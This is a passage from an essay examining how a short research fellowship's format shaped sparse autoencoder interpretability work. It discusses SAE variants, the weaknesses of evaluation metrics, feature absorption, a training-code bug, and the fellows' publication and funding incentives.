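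SAE work suited the sprint well. To test whether a change to the sparsity penalty improved an SAE, a pair of fellows could train one SAE with the change and one without, compare their L0 and loss, and spend the second week reading dashboards for latents that appeared in only one. If the change made no difference, they still had two working SAEs and a table comparing them, whereas few research questions give a newcomer something presentable when the main idea fails.

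But other interpretability methods were equally quick. Researchers can measure a linear probe's accuracy as soon as they have trained it. In activation patching, they copy activations from one prompt into the model's run on another and measure how the output changes, which takes minutes on GPT-2 small. The sprint can therefore explain why Nanda's trainees avoided slow questions, but not why they would prefer SAEs to other fast methods. The lectures and reading list, which Nanda chose, are a more likely reason for that preference.

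The closing symposium also rewarded work that was easy to show. Rocket and colleagues report that an average of 15 people scored each talk out of 100, with 50 points for "what", 30 for "why" and 20 for style. A dashboard makes a good slide because the audience can see that a latent responds to apologies. Explaining how that latent would help prevent harm from an AI system takes longer and earns fewer points.

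The midway research plan, by contrast, was graded mostly on the threat (20 points out of 100) and the theory of how the research would reduce it (40 points). The planned work was worth the other 40. But by then, Nanda's fellows had been working on their topics since December.

### Better numbers and better SAEs

Nobody has a complete list of the concepts inside GPT-2 small, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. They use L0 and reconstruction error as proxies instead. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE with unlimited latents could give every activation vector its own latent. Both scores would be perfect, with an L0 of 1 and zero reconstruction error, but a researcher would learn nothing from the SAE.

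To find out how far the proxies mislead in practice, the researchers trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and on Pythia-160M. They scored the SAEs on eight measures, including the familiar loss recovered and automated interpretation. Most of the others test whether an SAE separates concepts for which labelled data exist. One measures feature absorption. For example, a latent for words starting with S might be active on 95% of them but inactive on the rest because other latents represent those words instead. Another, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender as a clue to profession. The researchers switch off the few latents most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier improves at recognising professions.

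Gains on the familiar measures did not reliably carry over to other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn coarse and fine concepts together in nested dictionaries, reconstructed activations less well at a given L0 than two rival designs, but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of L0. Larger dictionaries generally raised loss recovered and interpretation scores, but absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A fellow who tracked only the familiar measures would have seen a bigger dictionary as an improvement.

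A fellow working with a small model might not have noticed the problem even with the new tests. On Pythia-160M, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, the Matryoshka design had no advantage in removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. The small models that made SAE projects affordable were therefore poorly suited to testing whether an SAE was good.

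The new measures also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six tests in SAEBench, a suite he had helped to build, and found that spurious correlation removal and a related test could give an SAE a lower score the longer it trained. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, although their results on absorption, which he didn't audit, and on other tests still support them.

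He also trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, each from three random starting points, to see whether the suite could tell similar SAEs apart. Only 7 of the 34 measures showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different variant won from each starting point. Fellows who trained each variant once and reported the best score on such a measure could easily have been reporting a chance result. Repeating each run three times would have been feasible on GPT-2 small, but a pair in the sprint would then have had time for only a third as many ideas.

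### How a wrong L0 can win

Reconstruction error was the steadiest measure in Chanin's audit, but it can still be lower for the wrong SAE. For example, suppose a model represents legal text by the direction (1, 0) and case citations by (0, 1), and citations occur only in legal text. A token with both has the activation vector (1, 1). An SAE with the two correct directions, but only one latent allowed per token, can return (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the squared error is 1 either way. If the citation latent instead points along (1, 1), the error falls to zero, but the latent no longer represents citations alone.

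Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in a larger artificial dataset. They created 50 concepts with known directions, with an average of 11 active at a time, and trained SAEs with different values of L0. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the concepts exactly. With an L0 of 5, it mixed together concepts that tended to occur together, and its mean squared error was 2.73. The correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. A researcher who compared the two on a plot of L0 against reconstruction, the standard way to compare SAE designs, would have rejected the correct one. Too high an L0 also produced mixed latents, though many latents remained correct.

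In a real language model, the right L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for it by measuring how much the decoder directions overlap, reasoning that mixed latents share components and so point in similar directions. On Gemma 2 2B, SAEs were also best at detecting labelled concepts at the L0 found this way. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

Karvonen and colleagues, however, had found that no single L0 was best on all their tests. Lower values often made latents easier for people to interpret, while values above 400 did better on some tests of separation, and they recommended 50 to 150 as a compromise. If every SAE had one correct L0, the tests should have agreed more closely, unless the tests are at fault, which Chanin's later audit makes plausible. The artificial data prove that better reconstruction can come with worse latents. How often this happens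 in language models is much less certain, because the main experiments assume perpendicular concepts and a known number of them. Bloom faced this uncertainty in practice in early 2024, when he wrote that it was unclear how many latents should be active on a token.

### Interpretation scores for untrained models

Automated interpretation tests meaning directly, but that doesn't necessarily make it safer. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested it on models that had learned nothing. They randomised the weights of Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version kept the original embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input, and another randomised those too. They also used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model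 fresh random noise for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on all of these with 100 million tokens of text, then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model explain and score 100 latents from each SAE. On the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On the smallest, the randomised models scored noticeably lower than the trained one, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose interpretation scores also differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

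A random network can score well because it still responds to the same word in much the same way each time. A latent that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to explain and predict, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models, as one would expect if those layers handle more abstract concepts, while latents in the randomised models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The average interpretation score did not reflect this difference.

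Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs capture only what a random model contains. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Chanin's co-author, defends SAEs more strongly. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he argues that the result more likely shows that automated interpretation is "still pretty bad", and he expects it to improve as AI systems write more specific descriptions. His reading is reasonable, and the token measurements support it, but it implies that the interpretation scores are unreliable. On either reading, a fellow who had reported high scores as evidence of discovered concepts would lose that evidence.

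### Deadlines and weak evidence

These measures are good at showing whether training has gone wrong. A low share of live latents or a high reconstruction loss points to a fault that a fellow can fix the same day. They are much worse at showing whether the latents are the concepts the model itself uses. A two-week sprint leaves hardly any time to check that, so in this respect the measures were better suited to short projects than to the science.

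However, the deadline was not the main reason people relied on these measures. Karvonen and colleagues describe the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as the primary evaluation for new SAE designs, and researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind used it too, without a symposium deadline to meet. Fellows could also criticise the measures within the program. Fifteen people built SAEBench as part of MATS, and MATS lists Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's paper as a fellow's work.

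Researchers already knew about the weaknesses. In the post that announced his SAEs, Bloom wrote that the field lacked good metrics for interpretability and reconstruction quality, which made it hard to know whether researchers were optimising what they cared about. Some of the missing checks would have fitted into a sprint. At his prices, training an SAE on a randomised GPT-2 small would have cost about $1.50 and taken three hours, and scoring 100 of its latents would cost about $9 at the 2025 rate. Bricken and colleagues had already published a comparison of this kind in 2023. A lack of time or money can't explain why this comparison didn't become routine.

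## The case for program format: one method, many separate projects

With ten fellows working in pairs in the winter of 2024, Nanda needed about five projects that could run at the same time. SAEs made this easy because a researcher can change one part of an SAE, leave the rest alone, and compare the result with the original. Each such change can be a separate project.

### The parts of an SAE

A researcher must first choose where in the language model to attach the SAE. Each transformer layer adds to the residual stream through attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual stream, and Bricken and colleagues on the activations inside an MLP. In a MATS project, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of attention. Jack Lindsey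 and colleagues at Anthropic later introduced the crosscoder, which uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers.

Researchers can also change the rule that keeps most latents at zero. The original L1 penalty makes active latents too small, as in the citation example. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed Gated SAEs, which determine whether a latent is active separately from how large it should be. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest latents on each token, a rule called TopK that dates back to 2014. Rajamanoharan's team then proposed JumpReLU, which sets each latent to zero below its own threshold and leaves it unchanged above. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxed the TopK rule so that some tokens could use more latents than others.

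Other projects changed what the network has to predict. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) trained a network to predict an MLP's output from its input. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) required the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own.

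| Variant | What it changed | Date | Researchers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE on the residual stream | starting point | September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues | Fellowship (MATS) |
| L1 SAE on an MLP | starting point | October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues | Laboratory (Anthropic) |
| Gated SAE | sparsity rule | April 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Laboratory (Google DeepMind) |
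| Transcoder | prediction target | April 2024 | Dunefsky and colleagues | Fellowship (MATS) |
| TopK SAE | sparsity rule | June 2024 | Gao and colleagues | Laboratory (OpenAI) |
| Attention-output SAE | place in the model | June 2024 (paper) | Kissane and colleagues | Fellowship (MATS) |
| JumpReLU SAE | sparsity rule | July 2024 | Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Laboratory (Google DeepMind) |
| BatchTopK SAE | sparsity rule | July 2024 | Bussmann, Leask and Nanda | Fellowship (MATS) |
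| Crosscoder | place in the model | October 2024 | Lindsey and colleagues | Laboratory (Anthropic) |
| Matryoshka SAE | loss | March 2025 (paper) | Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues | Fellowship (MATS), with an outside researcher |

The list isn't complete, but fellows made half of the variants on it and laboratories made the other half. The laboratory researchers had no ten-week deadline, so the deadline can't be the only reason for making variants. The two groups also overlapped, because Nanda co-wrote six of the ten, including both from Google DeepMind.

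Four places, five sparsity rules and two prediction targets would give 40 combinations, though not all make sense. Fellows could also study the SAEs themselves without changing the training method. Bussmann and several colleagues trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of another SAE and found that a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". In *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, Leask et al. (2024) moved latents from a large SAE into a smaller one to see which added something new. Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann were fellows together, and the stitching paper was a separate workshop paper from BatchTopK.

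### BatchTopK: sharing latents across tokens

With TopK, a researcher can choose L0 directly instead of trying several L1 penalties to see what L0 each one gives. But TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, however much there is to represent.

BatchTopK sets the limit for a whole batch of tokens. With $n$ tokens in the batch, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest latent values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose there are two tokens and $k = 2$, and the latents have these values before selection:

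| Token | Values before selection | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 1, 0.5 | 5, 1 | 5 |
| B | 4, 3, 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2 |

Both rules keep four values. If the latents' directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and all six latents together would rebuild both activations exactly, TopK leaves a squared error of 0.5² + 2² = 4.25. BatchTopK leaves a smaller error, 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, because it drops a value of 1 from token A to keep a value of 2 for token B.

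After training, this rule has an awkward consequence. Whether a latent is active on one token depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch. The researchers therefore replace the rule with a single threshold:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\right]$$

Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ of batch $X$ after selection. The threshold is the smallest value BatchTopK keeps in a batch, averaged over many batches. In the example, it would be 2, the smallest value BatchTopK kept.

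Bussmann and colleagues tested the rule on one layer each of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents, it gave a lower reconstruction error and a smaller rise in the language model's loss than TopK or JumpReLU at each of three values of $k$. On Gemma it also reconstructed the activations best, but it beat JumpReLU on the language model's loss only at $k = 16$, the sparsest setting. The number of active latents ranged from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. The researchers didn't directly test whether people could interpret the latents, but they expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK's because the designs are so similar.

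Bussmann first published the idea in *BatchTopK* (Bussmann, 2024) on 20 July 2024, during his fellowship with Nanda. He said he had tried it on "a single sweep", that the result might be a fluke of his setup, and that he didn't plan to investigate it much further. By December, the idea had become a workshop paper with tests on two models.

### Transcoders: following a calculation through an MLP

An ordinary SAE can show which concepts are present before and after an MLP, but it can't show in general how the MLP gets from one to the other. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that seems to activate another latent after the MLP. An experiment on one sentence can confirm the effect there, but it can't show whether English surnames would also activate the second latent, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Answering those questions requires accounting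 for a large number of neurons, whose effects depend on the sentence.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider network that has few active latents. Its encoder and decoder have the same form as an SAE's, but its loss compares the result with the MLP's output:

$$L = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

$\mathrm{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output, $z$ is the vector of its latents, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Once a researcher has trained transcoders for two layers, the direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one is simple to calculate:

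$$\text{contribution} = z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of the earlier latent, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $e_j$ is the row of encoder weights the later latent uses to read the residual stream. If $d_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $e_j$ is (2, 1), their dot product is 2. An earlier latent with a value of 3 then adds 6 to the later latent's sum before ReLU. The 2 depends only on the trained weights, so only the 3 changes from text to text. Effects that pass through attention need a further calculation, in which Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention pattern as fixed.

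As a test, the researchers tried to work out what a latent responds to without reading any of the text that activates it. For one latent in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small, the connections led back to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket, so they guessed that it responded to semicolons in academic citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". They then looked up the text that most activated the latent, and it confirmed their guess.

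The comparison with SAEs was much closer. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, the researchers judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE latents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders preserved the language model's loss at least as well as SAEs for a given number of active latents. But because compute was limited, the researchers tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, and they say better settings might have put SAEs ahead. The results support the modest claim that transcoders lose little or no quality compared with SAEs. Their main benefit is that they allow the calculation above, which ordinary SAEs don't.

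Two earlier groups had proposed transcoders without exploring them in detail, so the fellows could start from an existing idea. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) announced their first results on 30 April in *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*. Researchers have since used the method beyond language models. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), for example, applies it to models of biological cells.

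### Why a latent for S-words misses "short"

Projects that study existing SAEs can find problems for other projects to fix. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs have reliable latents for the first letter of a word. They chose this task because the right answer is always known. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, latent 6510 seemed to respond to tokens that start with S, but it stayed off for "short", even though the language model could spell the word and a linear probe could detect the S in the model's activations.

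Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510's did. But it was about five times as active on this token as latent 6510 was on others, so it added about the same amount of that direction to the residual stream. When the researchers removed that part from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had much effect on the model's spelling. The SAE's output still contained the general concept, even though the latent that appeared to represent it was inactive on this token.

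Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. A latent for a general concept stays off in some cases where it should be active, because a more specific latent has taken over its role. This happens because training rewards sparsity. Every "short" token starts with S, so one latent can represent both facts, and the SAE reconstructs the activation just as well with one active latent as with two. In an artificial dataset with four independent concepts, an SAE recovered all four exactly. When the researchers changed the data so that the second concept occurred only with the first, the SAE absorbed the first into the second.

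To measure how often absorption happens, they divided the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly. They counted a token as absorbed only if the expected latents were all off and a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling, so the rate is probably an underestimate. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and more often in larger and sparser ones. Someone using a latent to detect deceptive behaviour could therefore miss cases, and the latent's dashboard wouldn't reveal them because it shows only text that activates the latent.

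This project came out of LASR Labs, another short AI safety research program. Joseph Bloom was one of the authors.

### Matryoshka SAEs: a dictionary inside a dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to prevent absorption by training several dictionaries at once. The smallest contains only the first latents, the next contains those and some more, and the largest contains all of them. Each has to reconstruct the activation by itself:

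$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{aux}$$

$M$ is the set of dictionary sizes, $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $L_{aux}$ is an extra term that prevents dead latents. The first latents have to be useful without the later ones, which pushes them towards general concepts.

An example with two latents shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" by the direction (1, 0), and the word "short" adds (0, 1), so the token "short" has the activation vector (1, 1). The first latent represents "starts with S" and is in the small dictionary. The second is only in the large dictionary.

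| On the token "short" | Active latents | Error, small dictionary | Error, large dictionary | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents active | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second latent absorbs the first | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A standard SAE has only the large dictionary, where the error is the same with or without absorption, so the reward for sparsity favours absorption. In a Matryoshka SAE, absorption also leaves the small dictionary with nothing to represent the S in "short", which adds 1 to the loss. Whether this added loss prevents absorption depends on how strongly training rewards sparsity.

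Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, using five nested sizes, the smallest with 2,048 latents. With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent to represent a first letter instead of three. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% versus 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

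Matryoshka SAEs may not fix absorption in every case. In a comment on Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a reader described a general concept that occurs on 30% of tokens with a strength of 2, and a more specific one that occurs on 15% with a strength of 10. Leaving out the general concept adds an average squared error of 0.3 × 2² = 1.2, while leaving out the specific one adds 0.15 × 10² = 15, so the SAE would probably learn the specific concept first and merge the general one into it. Nabeshima also found some apparent absorption in Matryoshka SAEs, though less than in ordinary ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the nested structure also doesn't ensure that two training runs will find the same useful latents.

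### What a pair could do between meetings

A mentor's two hours a week were enough for one or two meetings. Between meetings, a pair comparing a new sparsity rule with an old one had plenty to do and needed few decisions from the mentor.

The GPT-2 small part of the BatchTopK paper shows how little this required. Its main comparisons involve 15 SAEs, each trained on a billion tokens. At the prices Bloom reported, training them would have cost less than $40, not counting runs to tune the settings. Such work may not have needed two people. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, an early post from the extension phase of the same fellowship, Bussmann implemented the method, ran the experiments and wrote the first draft. Leask joined early discussions and project meetings, and Nanda helped with decisions about implementation and experiments and edited the text.

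Using other people's SAEs saved further work. For the later paper, Bussmann and colleagues took six existing designs from the SAEBench collection and trained their own SAEs on the same data in the same order. They didn't have to train the SAEs they compared theirs with or invent the tests. Others could then build on their code. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used it to test an SAE that selects its latents with a different algorithm, matching pursuit.

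A comparison like this could lead to a paper even when the gain was small. The BatchTopK paper had mixed results against JumpReLU on the larger model, but it showed that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average sparsity. BatchTopK also let researchers set L0 directly instead of searching for it.

Projects that needed so little coordination could easily duplicate each other. Nabeshima and Bussmann independently developed Matryoshka SAEs, gave them the same name and published a week apart. Nabeshima's tests used a four-layer model trained on children's stories and Bussmann's used Gemma 2 2B, so each effectively replicated the other's result on a different model. Bussmann then suggested that they collaborate, or at least avoid duplicating work, and they shared first authorship of the Matryoshka SAE paper published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.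 Similarly, in a comment under *Transcoders enable fine-grained interpretable circuit analysis for language models*, one of that project's researchers was "pretty sure" that an unrelated MATS group was already working on the idea under discussion.

Other methods also had parts that researchers could vary. To train a linear probe, for example, a researcher has to choose a layer and either pick one token to read or combine the results for the whole text. Pairs could have divided those choices among themselves too. But separate SAE projects were easier to compare with each other, because researchers could test all their designs on the same text, whereas probes for different concepts have different labelled data.

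### The advice to stop climbing

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they would work less on SAEs, partly because linear probes had done better at detecting harmful requests. They advised people still working on SAEs to focus much less on "hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs", meaning inventing one design after another to get slightly better reconstruction at the same L0. They wanted more work on the limitations of SAEs, especially those that make SAEs less useful in practice.

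BatchTopK is the kind of paper some researchers wanted less of. It measured reconstruction and the language model's loss but did not test interpretability. If a program rewards quick comparisons, fellows have a good reason to produce more papers like it, whether or not the next small gain matters.

But short deadlines don't explain the whole pattern, because researchers with permanent jobs and far more compute had pursued the same gains. Rajamanoharan had led the work on Gated and JumpReLU SAEs at Google DeepMind, and Nanda, who also signed the advice, had co-written both papers and the one on BatchTopK, so the advice was partly self-criticism. In an update on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability research site, researchers likewise compared Gated and TopK SAEs with their standard design by L0 and reconstruction error, and reported a very significant improvement.

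Smith and colleagues didn't object to a change just because it was small. They described Matryoshka SAEs as "a fairly incremental change to the SAE loss" that seemed to have made substantial progress on absorption. They recommended projects that start from a known flaw, work out its cause, change the method and check whether the flaw is less common. The LASR Labs team had found absorption and provided a way to measure it, and the Matryoshka researchers changed the loss and used that measure to test the result. A pair could do either part in a short program. Both BatchTopK and the kind of project Smith and colleagues preferred could fit into ten weeks, so the format explains why fellows chose small changes better than it explains which ones they chose.

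Even the work that Smith and colleagues criticised sometimes proved useful to others. Bussmann and colleagues used BatchTopK to choose the active latents in their Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces another variant, uses BatchTopK in every SAE. One fellow needed only a single round of experiments to try this rule, and it has become a standard component, though its adoption is better evidence of its convenience than of the value of SAEs.

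The shared comparisons also covered only SAEs, so a fellow who compared BatchTopK with TopK could learn which was the better SAE, but not whether a linear probe would have been more useful than either. Testing that required a practical task and a well-tuned non-SAE method, which made it a less convenient project to give a newcomer.

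## The case for program format: publication on the fellowship's calendar

Ten weeks is too short to get a paper through a machine learning conference, where reviewing alone takes months. But a fellow could publish a finished experiment the same day on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers post and discuss their work without peer review. Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski, the MATS fellows who trained SAEs on the output of attention, released three reports there before their ten weeks ended, though their hardest question took until June.

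### From the sprint to a workshop paper

| Date in 2024 | Point in the program | What the fellows released |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January | Research phase, week 2 | An SAE on a two-layer model, from the December sprint |
| 3 February | Research phase, week 4 | SAEs on all 12 attention layers of GPT-2 small |
| 6 March | Research phase, week 9 | Descriptions of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small |
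| 21 June | Extension phase, week 12 | A study of one known calculation and a tool for tracing others |
| Late June | Extension phase | The paper |

The first result was ready before the ten weeks began. In *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied Anthropic's method to the second attention layer of a two-layer language model. Training took one night on a single GPU. The sparse autoencoder had 16,384 latents, of which about a quarter were dead and about 12 were active on an average token. The fellows looked at the first 50 latents and judged 82% of the live ones interpretable.

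The fellows studied three latents more closely. One predicts "board" by induction, repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. If "board" came after "black" once, the latent predicts it after the next "black" too. When the fellows switched this latent off, 82% of the increase in the model's loss came from tokens where "board" was the right answer. The latent depended almost entirely on one attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The fellows found 586 latents that drew mostly on that head, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for induction, compared with 3 of 500 latents that drew on it very little. They posted these results, which were a lot for a two-week sprint, on the ninth day of the research phase.

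Less than three weeks later, they had repeated the method on GPT-2 small. They called their second post, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* (2024), an interim report and wrote that the larger model hadn't needed much iteration. Many of the latents matched mechanisms that researchers had already found in GPT-2 small, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. The fellows took this as a sign that the SAEs worked, but warned that they had probably noticed these latents more easily because they knew what to look for.

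*Attention Output SAEs* (Conmy, 2024) collects the posts as a series of four, the third of which covers every attention head in GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024), the paper that came out of the series, describes the method. Krzyzanowski read the ten latents that drew most on each head, up to 1,440 in all. All ten were closely related for only 14 heads, so the fellows estimated that about 90% of the heads have more than one role. They checked one of the other heads without using SAEs. On two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses, switching that head off hurt performance more than switching off any other head in its layer.

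The fourth post appeared 15 weeks after the third, a gap longer than the whole research phase. In *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* (2024), the fellows ask whether SAEs could reveal something new about a calculation that other researchers had studied in detail by hand. When a sentence introduces "John and Mary" and breaks off as John is giving a drink to someone, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but they couldn't work out what the signal was.

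The fellows switched off each latent in one layer in turn and found three that clearly mattered. All three responded to a repeated name, and which of them were active depended on whether the name had first appeared before or after "and". This suggested that the model tracks the name's position relative to "and", which the fellows then tested without SAEs. They replaced the names and added filler text in two places, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". When they copied the activations from these altered sentences into the two layers that carry the signal, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name, measured against a baseline with those activations set to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

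This is much stronger evidence than a dashboard, because the SAE led to a hypothesis that a separate experiment could have refuted. The fellows also reported that their SAEs were "pretty useless for the later layers". In the first layer and most of the second half of the model, the reconstructions distorted the activations too much for this task, so nobody could use the SAEs to follow the calculation from start to finish.

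The paper also improved on the February figures. In the last layer of GPT-2 small, 84% of the latents were dead, so only about five of the 30 latents the fellows first looked at would have been live. For the paper they rated 30 live latents in every layer, and the interpretable share in the last layer fell from 66% to 63%. Joseph Bloom added an SAE for one layer of a 2-billion-parameter model. The authors credit support from MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on AI safety and other long-term risks and paid for many extension projects.

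In ten weeks, the fellows could train the SAEs, describe their latents and survey the heads. They needed the extension to test whether this work helped explain a calculation. As the format explanation predicts, fellows with more time took on a slower question, though they were still working on SAEs.

Other projects had different timelines. The transcoder project came from the same cohort, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda announced their first results on 30 April, more than six weeks after the research phase ended. BatchTopK went from a first post to a workshop paper in about five months. Some results stayed informal, such as those in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a write-up on a personal website. It describes another two-week MATS sprint, spent training SAEs on the vectors that attention heads use to decide which tokens to read from.

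### Why fellows needed something to show

At the end of the winter program, over 60% of fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety research. This was the most common obstacle, according to Rocket and colleagues. But the share had fallen since the start of the program, whereas it had risen in the previous summer's cohort. The MATS staff inferred that the winter fellows had aimed more deliberately at publishable projects, while more of the summer fellows had kept changing direction or done work they couldn't publish. The survey is weak evidence for this, because the cohorts had different people and mostly different mentors, but the staff said this explanation matched their own impressions.

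Mentors thought that 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could be first author of a paper at a top conference within a year if they wanted to. Such a paper could greatly strengthen later applications from a fellow without a PhD or a list of publications.

Money was a more immediate reason to have results early. Fellows received a stipend of $4,800 a month during the program, and those who wanted to continue after March usually needed a grant. Forty-two fellows applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for the extension, and 30 got funding. Five others could use grants they had from before the program. An outside grant also improved a fellow's chances of getting into the extension, because MATS treated it as an independent judgement of the research. Funding became a more common obstacle over the ten weeks, perhaps because fewer mentors than in the summer hired their fellows right after the program.

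The research plan that many fellows reused in their grant applications was due around the second week of February. By then, Kissane and Krzyzanowski had published two posts, and Bloom had released his twelve SAEs. Grantmakers could judge them on this work as well as their proposals, while a fellow still building an experiment had only a proposal to show. But Rocket and colleagues don't report whether applicants with public results did better, and since 30 of 42 applications succeeded, a public result almost certainly wasn't required unless most fellows had one.

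These incentives applied to every topic, since an evaluations researcher needed a grant as much as an SAE researcher did. But the need for early results could favour projects that would have a first result by February over those that would have none until April, and SAE projects usually had one by February.

### An error found overnight

Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* went online on 2 February, in the fourth week of the research phase. He credited much of the reduction in training time to ghost gradients, an extra loss term meant to revive dead latents. By the next day, a reader had pointed out an error in the code.

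For a latent whose sum before ReLU is $h$, the ghost-gradient calculation should use $e^h$. A dead latent has a negative $h$ on every token, but $e^h$ still changes with it. At $h = -2$ it is about 0.14, and at $h = -1$ about 0.37. Training can therefore tell which way to adjust the latent's encoder weights. Bloom's code applied ReLU first and calculated

$$e^{\mathrm{ReLU}(h)} = e^0 = 1$$

for every dead latent on every token. A small change to the encoder weights made no difference to this value, so the extra term gave training no information about how to bring the latent back to life.

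Bloom added a note about the error to the top of the post and began running comparison experiments. In a second note he reported that the SAEs were still quite good. A correct version of ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead latents, but his SAEs hadn't benefited from one. The later layers had few dead latents because he had made the dictionary smaller. He had done this after he thought ghost gradients were working, and the resulting improvement had hidden the bug.

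The error was in the training code and didn't change how well the finished SAEs reconstructed activations, so it didn't affect people who only downloaded them. But people who wanted to train their own had received wrong advice about what kept the share of dead latents low. The corrections are at the top of the post, but the text further down still credits ghost gradients, so a reader who skips to the results gets the old explanation.

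Bloom could probably have found out before publishing that ghost gradients were contributing little. One more three-hour run, with the smaller dictionary and no ghost gradients, would have given a similar result. A fellow with a plan due the next week and a talk in March had a reason to post first and run the comparison later, although Bloom never blamed the deadline.

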